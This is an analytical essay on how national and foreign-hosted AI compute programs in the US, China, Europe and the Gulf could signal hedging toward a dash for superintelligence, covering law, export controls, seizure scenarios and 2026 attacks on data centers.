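The strongest evidence that Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant for weapons was its size, which was too small to fuel civilian power reactors but suited to making bomb material. Size can't provide similar evidence about AI data centers, because any cluster large enough to build superintelligence is also large enough for commercial use.

A gigawatt data center is harder to hide than a small enrichment plant, which is fairly easy to hide because centrifuges use little electricity. The data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the owner would have to release that heat at the surface even if the chips were inside a mountain. Building underground could hide the layout of a very large cluster but probably not its existence, so the main purpose of underground construction would be to survive an attack.

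Commercial owners have had other reasons to build underground. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, opened a data center in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou in 2018, partly because the tunnels stay cool. However, a company would rarely accept several years of delay to bury a gigawatt cluster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of dashes and 0.5% of commercial build-ups involve a huge underground site. By the method in the previous section, seeing one would raise a 5% suspicion of a dash to 51%. Not seeing one would lower the 5% only to about 4.5%, because a government in a hurry would use chips already running above ground.

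The threat of sabotage makes an underground site weaker evidence, because more honest owners would want to bury their data centers if governments openly prepared to attack them. If the share of commercial build-ups with underground sites rose from 0.5% to 3%, seeing an underground site would raise the suspicion only to 15%. Hendrycks and Khoja's inference therefore depends mostly on the rival's refusal to negotiate or allow inspections, since an honest owner would have less reason to refuse.

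An agreement not to fortify data centers could focus on prohibiting the burial of very large clusters, which takes years of digging that satellites can see. It could still allow guards, fences, drone defenses and strong cybersecurity. The 2015 nuclear deal offers a model for existing sites. Iran kept its underground facility at Fordow but agreed to stop enriching uranium there for fifteen years, with inspectors checking that it did.

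## When a national compute program counts as hedging

A rival can learn something about a single site from its size or the amount of rock above it. But hedging is a policy, and governments usually write their policies down, so presidential orders and five-year plans may be better evidence of hedging than buildings are. However, the people who write these documents have reasons to exaggerate.

### A test for AI

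The definitions of nuclear hedging by Levite and Eisenstadt suggest a test for AI with three conditions, and a program counts as hedging only if it meets all of them:

- Surplus: the country has more computing capacity than customers are likely to pay for, or capacity of a kind they don't want.
- Decision: someone who could order a dash has chosen to keep the means for one.
- Signal: the government wants rivals to notice the option, or takes trouble to hide it.

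Capacity with no commercial use is easier to identify in uranium enrichment than in chips. Iran's Fordow plant would have needed decades to produce a year's fuel for one power station, whereas customers will rent almost any number of good chips if the price is low enough. A government can also take chips from paying customers, so a country with no spare chips may still have the option to build superintelligence. The type of computing capacity a government buys is therefore better evidence of hedging than the amount. Few businesses would pay for an isolated site that can withstand the best intelligence services, so a ministry that pays for a very large one is buying something the market would not have built.

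A signal is weak evidence by itself, because companies boast to investors and hide their methods from competitors. The test depends mostly on the decision, which is the hardest part for outsiders to check. It is stricter than Levite's definition, which only requires a country to appear to have an option. By his standard, the United States and China would both already be hedgers, so the term would not help anyone judge a particular program.

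### Washington's programs

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked the Pentagon to give the AI industry's supplies the highest priority rating, so that manufacturers would fill the project's orders before those of other customers.

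In Narang's terms, such a program would have been a sprint rather than a hedge, because a government racing to acquire a capability is no longer holding it in reserve. The commission cannot commit the government to anything, so its report is evidence only of what some people in Washington wanted.

President Trump used similar language a year later when he launched the Genesis Mission. In the order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, he described "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The program is narrower than this language suggests. The Department of Energy is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) presents it as a program for scientific discovery.

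The department's own machines are also small by commercial standards. The largest it had announced by then, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is about 250,000 H100-equivalents by peak speed, or less than 2% of what the five largest American owners held at the end of 2025.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, comes closer to meeting the test. It gave officials 90 days to plan how the armed forces and intelligence agencies would get enough advanced computing. The plan should include new high-security AI facilities "to support next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The memorandum also ordered a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could call on, and directed the Department of Energy to apply the Genesis Mission to national security.

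Few commercial customers want the kind of capacity the secure facilities provide. The president made the decision himself and said its purpose was "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He published the memorandum but put the most sensitive matters in a classified annex. A Chinese analyst could reasonably see a government preparing a place to make a dash for superintelligence and a list of people to staff it.

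The same document also supports a more ordinary explanation, that the military needs secure computers to use chatbots on secret documents. Trump told the agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, so in June 2026 the government believed it was behind ordinary customers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the new facilities as places "to run future AI systems at scale", and adds that eight AI companies had agreed in May to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks.

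Automated researchers would also need chips for running models, so that stated purpose does not rule out a dash to superintelligence. The size of a site would be better evidence, since 20,000 chips could supply AI to many thousands of analysts, while a million would need another explanation. Either site would need money from Congress, so outsiders may be able to see roughly how large the program becomes.

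### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, they promised to assess risks, run their own checks on their models' abilities and behavior, and accept outside reviews. Signing was voluntary, and the accord appears to have no legal force.

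If the accord were part of a hedge, it would probably give the government some control over computing power. But of the five companies that own about 71% of the world's AI chips, only Google and Meta signed. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not, though a dash to build superintelligence would probably draw on their clouds first. The accord deals with how models behave, which was a reasonable concern after the summer's hacking incidents.

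The next steps were mostly administrative. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on October 15, which gives it until mid-February to settle how the government should handle the technology. The members commissioned a report on AI risk and discussed no new laws or rules. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bracewell, 2026) explains that the Justice Department announced its own task force in November to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states.

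At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, is building a system through which laboratories will warn the government of breaches and other incidents. The system could matter for a dash to superintelligence because officials would learn sooner what the laboratories' models can do. But a government that only feared another attack like the one on Hugging Face would want the same reports, so the system is weak evidence of hedging.

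The name of the accord is even weaker evidence. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By November the Pentagon had renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and the office's head spoke of using "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programs continue unchanged, and that under Marine Corps guidance the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. An analyst in Beijing searching American documents for "superintelligence" would find hundreds of new mentions, nearly all about ordinary software.

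### Chips that belong to companies

The American government owns few of the chips that a dash would use, and its stated policy is to cooperate with the companies that own them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. An executive order of June 2026 likewise refers to "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026), and its framework for the most advanced models is voluntary (Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

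A state's ability to hedge with privately owned computing capacity depends on whether its government could take control of that capacity before a rival responded. Japanese power companies own Japan's plutonium, but estimates of Japan's nuclear latency still include it.

In the United States the main legal instrument is the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president require companies to fill government orders before any others. Further powers let him require a capable company to accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defense requires. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, works through what these powers would mean for an AI company. His analysis concerns a single dispute, but it extends fairly easily to a dash:

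| What the government might demand | Legal basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| First place in the queue for cloud computing or a model that a company already sells | Priority orders | Firm: agencies use them routinely |
| A data center cleared of its other customers | Allocation of facilities | Uncertain: the wording is broad, but presidents have hardly used it since the Korean War |
| A model without the limits its maker puts in contracts | Priority orders or allocation | Disputed: the two sides disagree on whether this is the same product |
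| Training of a new or altered model | Compelled contracts | Weak: the act does not clearly cover products a company doesn't make |

Building superintelligence would fall in the last row. Courts have also become skeptical of agencies claiming very large powers from vague wording. A company might argue that its training choices are protected speech. The act excludes employment contracts, so the president could not use it to force researchers to keep working. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power.

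The law therefore gives Washington a stronger claim on chips than on the people and methods needed to use them in a dash to superintelligence. Even the claim on chips could be slow to enforce. Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply with an order it opposed, since refusal is a crime, but would ask a court for a temporary halt, which judges can sometimes grant within days.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic still refused, and according to the law firm Jones Walker, the government then designated it a supply-chain risk, which works as a procurement blacklist. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy, although agencies may grant exceptions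 of up to a year.

Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat can change a company's behavior. It can, but if the company ends up not working for the Pentagon, the threat has not given the government any control over its chips or staff. The Defense Production Act also needs periodic renewal, and when Rozenshtein wrote, it was due to lapse in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that Trump invoked it again in October, using its funding powers to raise fuel output.

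The US government could direct more computing capacity than China's even if its legal authority reached a much smaller share of domestic chips. If it could direct only a tenth of the 14 million H100-equivalents that the five largest owners held at the end of 2025, it would have 1.4 million. If Beijing directed two-thirds of the roughly 1.8 million in China, it would have 1.2 million.

Private ownership also makes the American case unusual because several American AI companies openly want superintelligence, whereas Japanese power companies do not want a bomb. OpenAI or Google might reach the capability that a dash would aim for even if the president declined to order one or never considered it. The test is whether someone in authority has kept an option open. The US government may do so just by not closing it, in which case a rival would have no decision to detect.

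### China's computing network

China's national computing network grew out of the East Data, West Computing plan. The government wants to connect that plan's eight hubs with other public data centers so that users anywhere can rent computing power from any of them. The industry ministry aims to link the country's public computing power under common standards by 2028.

The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published in October 2025, go further. They call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies, and for building new infrastructure, including the computing network, moderately ahead of demand.

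Building ahead of demand creates surplus capacity almost by definition. A suspicious American could add that a linked network would give officials in Beijing a live inventory of much of the country's computing capacity and a way to assign it. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 would also help them, because it lets the state requisition civilian property once it has ordered a mobilization, and state-owned telephone companies already run many of the data centers. As early as April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to developing AGI.

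Yet China has built roads, railways and power lines ahead of demand for decades, and uses the same phrase for them. The computing surplus also seems to have come more from waste than from strategy. Local governments and investors rushed to build data centers after ChatGPT appeared, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that many were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity. Officials planned to sell the spare computing through the network. The leading developers were short of good chips, and a government quietly preparing a dash would presumably have moved such chips to them.

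The government's AI targets also focus more on use than invention. In August 2025 it set a goal for AI devices and agents to reach more than 90% of their potential users by 2030. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that Washington wrongly sees the Chinese AI effort as a "state-directed monolith". It cites the commercial strategies of the developer MiniMax, which gets about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Alibaba, which gives away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud.

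Competition among companies shows that Beijing is not making a dash for superintelligence now, but it is weaker evidence about whether Beijing is keeping the option. The party leadership could probably gather chips from ByteDance, Alibaba and the telecom companies with less legal trouble than an American president would face. But the network's spare capacity is mostly in the wrong places and often consists of weak or mismatched chips, which legal power cannot fix. On the public evidence, China meets the surplus condition, but the surplus adds little to its option to build superintelligence, and nobody has shown that its leaders have decided to hold that option.

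### Europe's gigafactories

Smaller powers are also building computing capacity, often under the label "sovereign AI". Nvidia coined the term for a country's ability to make its own AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points out that the idea suits Nvidia, because selling chips to governments would help protect it if its biggest American customers bought fewer.

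The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Germany's governing parties have agreed to host at least one. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced about €110 billion of investment pledges for AI in France, mostly for infrastructure. By comparison, American companies have committed over $500 billion a year to AI, according to The Cipher Brief's article.

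A gigafactory would give its owners little chance of a dash to superintelligence. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s nine years. The same number of chips 2.5 times as fast would still need more than three and a half years, with none left for experiments or paying users.

Europe does seem to be hedging, but against losing access to American technology. German politicians and the "Eurostack" movement, an informal coalition that wants European alternatives to that technology, worry about depending on foreign suppliers. In this respect Europe resembles Narang's insurance hedger, which prepares for the loss of an ally it relies on. Europeans want to be able to train and run useful models if access to American ones ends. Turning that ability into a bid for superintelligence would take a much larger program and a government able to command it. For now the Commission supplies money,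 member states supply sites and companies do most of the work, so no one person could order a dash for superintelligence.

The table lists what could change these judgments.

| Program | Who could order a dash with it | Evidence that would point to hedging | Evidence that would point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| American high-security facilities | The president, if Congress pays | Sites much larger than secret work requires, with networks fast enough for very large training runs | Modest sites that run several companies' models for troops and analysts |
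| Genesis Mission | The president, through the Department of Energy | Laboratories devote most of their chips to general-purpose models and stop publishing | A steady output of papers in physics, biology and materials science |
| China's computing network | The party leadership | Officials hold good chips idle while developers ask for them, or move them to one secret project | Spare capacity goes to paying customers |
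| European gigafactories | No single government | Defense ministries reserve large blocks of chips without saying why | Companies and universities rent most of the chips |

### What each side thinks of the other

American officials and executives often describe China as trying to win an AI race. When the 2024 commission published its report, Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if the United States slowed its AI development by more than its lead allowed, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

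Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organization GovAI, argues in ChinaTalk that much of the evidence for such fears is poor. Americans cite China's huge electricity supply, its engineers and its data, none of which makes up for its lack of chips. They also mistake ambitions stated in central policy documents for achievements. She reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025, while observers cite the few famous ones who went home.

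The AI Now Institute offers another reason to discount talk of a race. American companies have used such talk since the mid-2010s to argue against a data protection law, antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. Someone who says that China is about to win may be trying to avoid regulation. The fear can still be sincere, and a government can act on it even if companies find it convenient.

Chinese officials complain more about dominance than about a secret American project. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged the major powers in particular not to seek absolute military advantage through it. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in 2023, opposes technological monopolies and efforts to cut other countries off from AI supplies. Premier Li Qiang warned at a Shanghai conference in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries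 and companies.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who moved to Tsinghua University, said earlier that year that worsening relations between the two countries were damaging their cooperation on AI risks.

Trump's June memorandum would alarm someone who holds these views even without the idea of hedging, since Trump openly stated the goal of a lasting advantage. The habit that Qian criticizes in Americans could also mislead Chinese readers. A ministry in Beijing could see the 2024 commission's wish for a Manhattan Project, or the Pentagon's new office name, and wrongly conclude that such a project exists.

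On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead over China how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's answer is to keep the lead as large as possible. A government with that goal could always justify more chips, so neither it nor its rivals could say when it had more than it needed.

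## Computing capacity built on foreign soil

A government can keep an option open only if it controls what the option depends on. A data center in Texas or Guizhou gets its land, electricity and laws from a single country. When an American company runs American chips in Abu Dhabi, it shares control with the host government and the chipmaker. The US government also has some control, because it decides which countries may buy the most advanced American chips.

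### Four kinds of control

Whoever can send police or soldiers into a data center has physical possession of it. A government or utility that controls the power supply can shut the site down or keep it running. The chip supplier and the cloud operator provide software updates, spare parts and skilled support. The developer whose models run there normally controls the model weights.

| Kind of control | Who usually has it | How fast it works | Its main weakness |
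|---|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | The host | Hours | Chips are of little use without people who can run them |
| Power supply | The host, especially if the state owns the utilities | Seconds | Cutting the power stops everyone's work, including the host's |
| Software and spare parts | The chip supplier and the cloud operator | At once for remote access, months or years for parts | Installed chips can keep working without new parts for a long time |
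| Model weights | The developer | At once, if it deletes its copies in time | Nobody can take back a stolen copy |

A dash to superintelligence would need all four, or a substitute for each, and losing one could stop it. A data center abroad therefore gives several parties a veto but may give none of them a reliable breakout option. The chip supplier has the weakest claim to such an option, since it can withhold future chips but cannot use the installed ones itself.

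Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the same division from the host's side. A host does not automatically control the models foreigners train on its soil, and any model it keeps will fall behind without the developer's updates. But the host can inspect the site, tax it and require the operator to work with local partners.

Hosts know that foreign operators keep some control. At a conference in November 2026, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, called data centers "sovereign assets" and said protection must cover every vendor with remote access to their systems (Khaleej Times, *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). That is ordinary security advice, but an American operator could also use remote access to lock out a host that seized the operator's computers.

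### What the Gulf states are building

The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a joint AI campus near Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with a planned capacity of 5 GW. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the remaining 4 GW is still only planned.

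By August 2026, builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment, according to an executive of the data center company Khazna cited in Khaleej Times's *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, The National still described those 200 megawatts as due by the end of the year. Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) had promised 500 megawatts by then, but 200 megawatts matches the combined capacity of the two buildings.

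The owner and the host are hard to separate here because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The Americans are mainly suppliers, partners and users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished one-gigawatt site could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

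Saudi Arabia's program belongs to Humain, a company controlled by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain aims to have 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Its latest order from Nvidia covers about 84 MW, or about 5% of the 2027 target. About 6,000 chips are due in the last quarter of 2026 and 21,000 from the middle of 2027. Humain has set aside 50 MW for an unnamed American client.

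Some of Humain's capacity is already running. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* describes clusters of Nvidia and AMD chips that serve Saudi government bodies and companies, and reports that the American software firm Adobe is moving some of its AI work to Humain. Ownership will vary by site. The infrastructure firm DataVolt will own and operate the buildings at a campus planned for Oxagon, on the Red Sea, where the cloud company Nebius may rent up to 50 megawatts from late 2027. Elon Musk has also announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain.

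### What Washington asks in return

In November 2025 the US government let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gave no details. At a little over 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 would use about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. Under the far more generous deal of May 2025, the UAE would be able to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan (2025) in *Global Compute and National Security*. Reuters reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers.

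In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of countries that is generally reserved for close allies. It kept the license requirement for advanced AI chips but exempted the buyers it trusted, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains:

| Buyer in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license |
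| Eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | No license |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027; then they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | A license, or approval case by case |

The expiry date gives Washington leverage over G42's next shipments, but not over chips already installed. The exemption for the armed forces is more surprising, since soldiers would carry out any seizure. If the armed forces can buy chips legally, the host has less reason to seize chips that belong to others, but it could also build up a stock that no American company operates. The July rule covers only the UAE, so it did not reduce Humain's dependence on American licenses.

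Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that some members of Congress want to add tighter chip controls to the annual defense bill. Neither Gulf governments nor the American companies that build there can assume that today's terms will last.

### If a host seized a gigawatt

Suppose a Gulf government sends soldiers into a finished 1 GW campus and expels the foreign staff. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in Abilene need more than 200 MW. At that rate, 1 GW would power a little under 500,000 chips. Each is worth about 2.5 H100s by peak speed, so the campus would hold about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

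Under the same assumptions as the million-chip estimate, including that chips run at 35% of their rated speed, the seized campus would perform about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP a day. The table compares it with smaller seizures.

| What the host seizes | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^27 FLOP | Time for 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 GB300 chips, one company's 2025 approval | about 88,000 | 12 months | 10 years |
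| Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts | about 240,000 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| A full gigawatt | about 1.2 million | 4 weeks | 9 months |

The host would need half the chips for experiments, which would double the estimate from nine months to eighteen. It would also have to know which experiments to run. The UAE has built its own language models, Jais and K2 Think (Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*), so its engineers have some relevant experience. But those models are much smaller than the leading American ones, and a team that can train a small model may fail repeatedly at a run thousands of times as expensive.

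A lack of spare parts would have a fairly small effect. Assuming 10% of the chips failed each year, the host would lose about 7% during a nine-month training run. But it could not buy newer chips, and at recent growth rates the world's computing power would roughly double over the same nine months, so American laboratories would be moving ahead while the host was still training.

But if the soldiers found a leading model's weights intact, the host could run thousands of copies as researchers without a huge training run. An operator that expected trouble could delete the weights remotely or never store them there. Even a foreign site that only serves customers needs working copies of the models it serves, so keeping the best models away from it would be safer.

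A host that seized a data center would also lose its future supply of chips. If the UAE seized the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, it could expect no American chips for the other four, and it would risk its relationship with a country whose troops are stationed nearby at Al Dhafra Air Base. Nothing public suggests that either Gulf government has considered seizure.

A host would lose less by threatening to cut the power, and could withdraw the threat more easily. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large hosts to members of OPEC, the oil producers' group, and argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give a host leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. A gigawatt of current chips would have been about 7% of the compute running at the end of 2025, although that share is shrinking as others add capacity.

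### Why companies build there anyway

Speed is the main commercial reason to build in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center takes about 22 months to build there and 24 in the United States. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, while an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, the UAE site is worth about 3.5% more over its life. The UAE is also adding power for data centers, including a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra.

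A war could erase the UAE's small lead. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs and war insurance, the UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States. With a year's delay and higher costs, it falls 7.8% behind and drops to sixth among the ten countries in the model.

The diplomatic argument for building abroad is that countries without American computing capacity will turn to China. Egan recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while offering partners elsewhere enough capacity for less advanced work. She supports continued projects in the Gulf, with safeguards to stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that America cannot build everything at home but would rather rely on a coalition of democracies than on Gulf autocracies.

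Egan's division of labor would help an American dash even if nobody trained a frontier model abroad. A company could move its customers to data centers in the Gulf and use the chips this freed in Texas. A gigawatt abroad could free as many as 1.2 million H100-equivalents at home, and customers would hardly notice. A government could then begin a dash without cutting off thousands of customers and thereby warning its rivals. An analyst in Beijing should therefore give some weight to American sites in the Gulf, even though the US government could not count on using them directly.

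Running the dash itself at a foreign site would be a poor choice. The host country's utility would see how much power the campus used, local staff might learn what the campus was doing, and either could tell another government. A foreign site also gives thieves more ways to steal the model weights, and they need only one copy. Even a developer that trusts its own security may have to let a state-controlled company manage the building.

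Close allies are less likely to steal or seize anything, but they offer less capacity. The European Union hosts under 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, and South Korea and Australia have no large AI cluster publicly known to be running, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They estimate that a new data center would take 34 months in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Egan wants the United States to treat Britain and Australia as trusted partners in frontier AI through AUKUS, their three-way security pact. Even those governments would control the local power supply and could refuse to let their territory be used for a dash they thought reckless. That veto might mildly reassure a rival worried about American intentions.

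### Attacks on data centers in 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, showed that the danger of attack was real. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Reuters. Amazon said that drones had directly struck the two Emirati sites, damaging their structures and disrupting power. Its cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September.

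In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. The National reports that Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, threatened data centers across the region again in October. None of these reports describes a strike on the Stargate site, and Khazna says its existing data centers kept running throughout the war.

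These attacks are weak evidence of whether states would sabotage a bid for superintelligence, because Iran was already at war and the damaged sites sold ordinary cloud services. But they make it hard to argue that governments would regard data centers as off limits. An attacker might also see less risk in hitting an American company's building in the Gulf than one in Texas.

Stargate UAE's location makes such an attack more dangerous. Delaney advises keeping data centers away from critical military infrastructure, but Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under fire during the war. A missile aimed at the computers could easily be mistaken for an attack on the soldiers.

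Reuters reported in September that Emirati officials were likely to replace the single 5 GW campus with sites spread across the country. They were considering air defenses, underground construction and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said work was progressing as planned and its details were under continuous review. The March strikes give even an owner who isn't planning a dash a reason to build this way, so hardened sites in the Gulf would be weak evidence of preparation for one. Spreading the chips out would also make seizing them less useful for one large training run, but would matter less to a host that wanted to run thousands of automated researchers.

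### Shared enrichment plants and stationed weapons

A country that invests in a foreign data center could lose access to it, and might then want a domestic one. Iran's investment in a foreign uranium enrichment plant is a precedent. In the 1970s Iran lent France about $1 billion for Eurodif, a jointly owned plant on French soil, and obtained an indirect stake of about 10%. After the 1979 revolution the two governments fell out, and Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have since cited the experience as a reason to enrich at home.

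Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had more success with Urenco, the enrichment company they set up under a 1970 treaty. Joint ownership made it difficult for any of them to secretly use a plant to make weapons material, but it did not protect the technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs in the mid-1970s and took them home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment program. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge descends from one of those designs. Khan needed years to turn the drawings into working machines, whereas a thief with model weights needs only enough chips to run them.

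American nuclear bombs stationed in Europe are a closer analogy to a data center on foreign soil. The United States guards the bombs and fits them with coded locks, while the host country controls the land around the base. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, Turkish authorities cut the outside power to Incirlik Air Base, where the United States is widely believed to store nuclear bombs. The base ran on generators for about a week. A gigawatt data center would need its own power station to keep running through a similar cutoff.

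When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, roughly 1,900 strategic warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, but Moscow held the codes and controlled the launch systems. Ukraine might eventually have bypassed these controls, but it gave up the warheads by 1996 in return for security assurances, compensation and aid. A government that seized a data center might likewise find that bargaining with it was the best use.

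A host country that seized the chips would lose bargaining power over time, since they would be out of date within a few years. But unlike a bomb with a coded lock, which is hard for a thief to use, an ordinary AI chip will run whatever software its new owner loads.

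## Export controls, China's longer breakout time and the incentive to act first

Ordinary AI chips work for whoever holds them, so the United States tries to control who gets them. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it and its allies also restrict sales of the machines and memory that Chinese companies need to make their own. These controls lengthen the time China would need to match an American attempt to build superintelligence quickly. Chinese leaders may conclude that their position will only get worse, and some governments that expected to lose ground to a rival have attacked instead of waiting.

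### The rules in late 2026

American policy on chip exports loosened and then tightened within a year. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews each sale. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions: shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the government collects a 25% tariff.

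The department approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to congressional records described in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Over 30% were for companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have increased China's stock by roughly half, from about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

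In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was limiting imports too, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. It let some H200s through in August, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and did not explain why. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

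That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of this generation of chips to China for the quarter that ended in October. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet sold most of them or the count is too high.

If the count is right, any estimate of China's latent capacity should include the chips, because Hong Kong is Chinese territory and Beijing can give the missing permission. Adding 600,000 chips to 1.8 million would cut the time for a 10^28 FLOP run using every chip from about six months to about four and a half.

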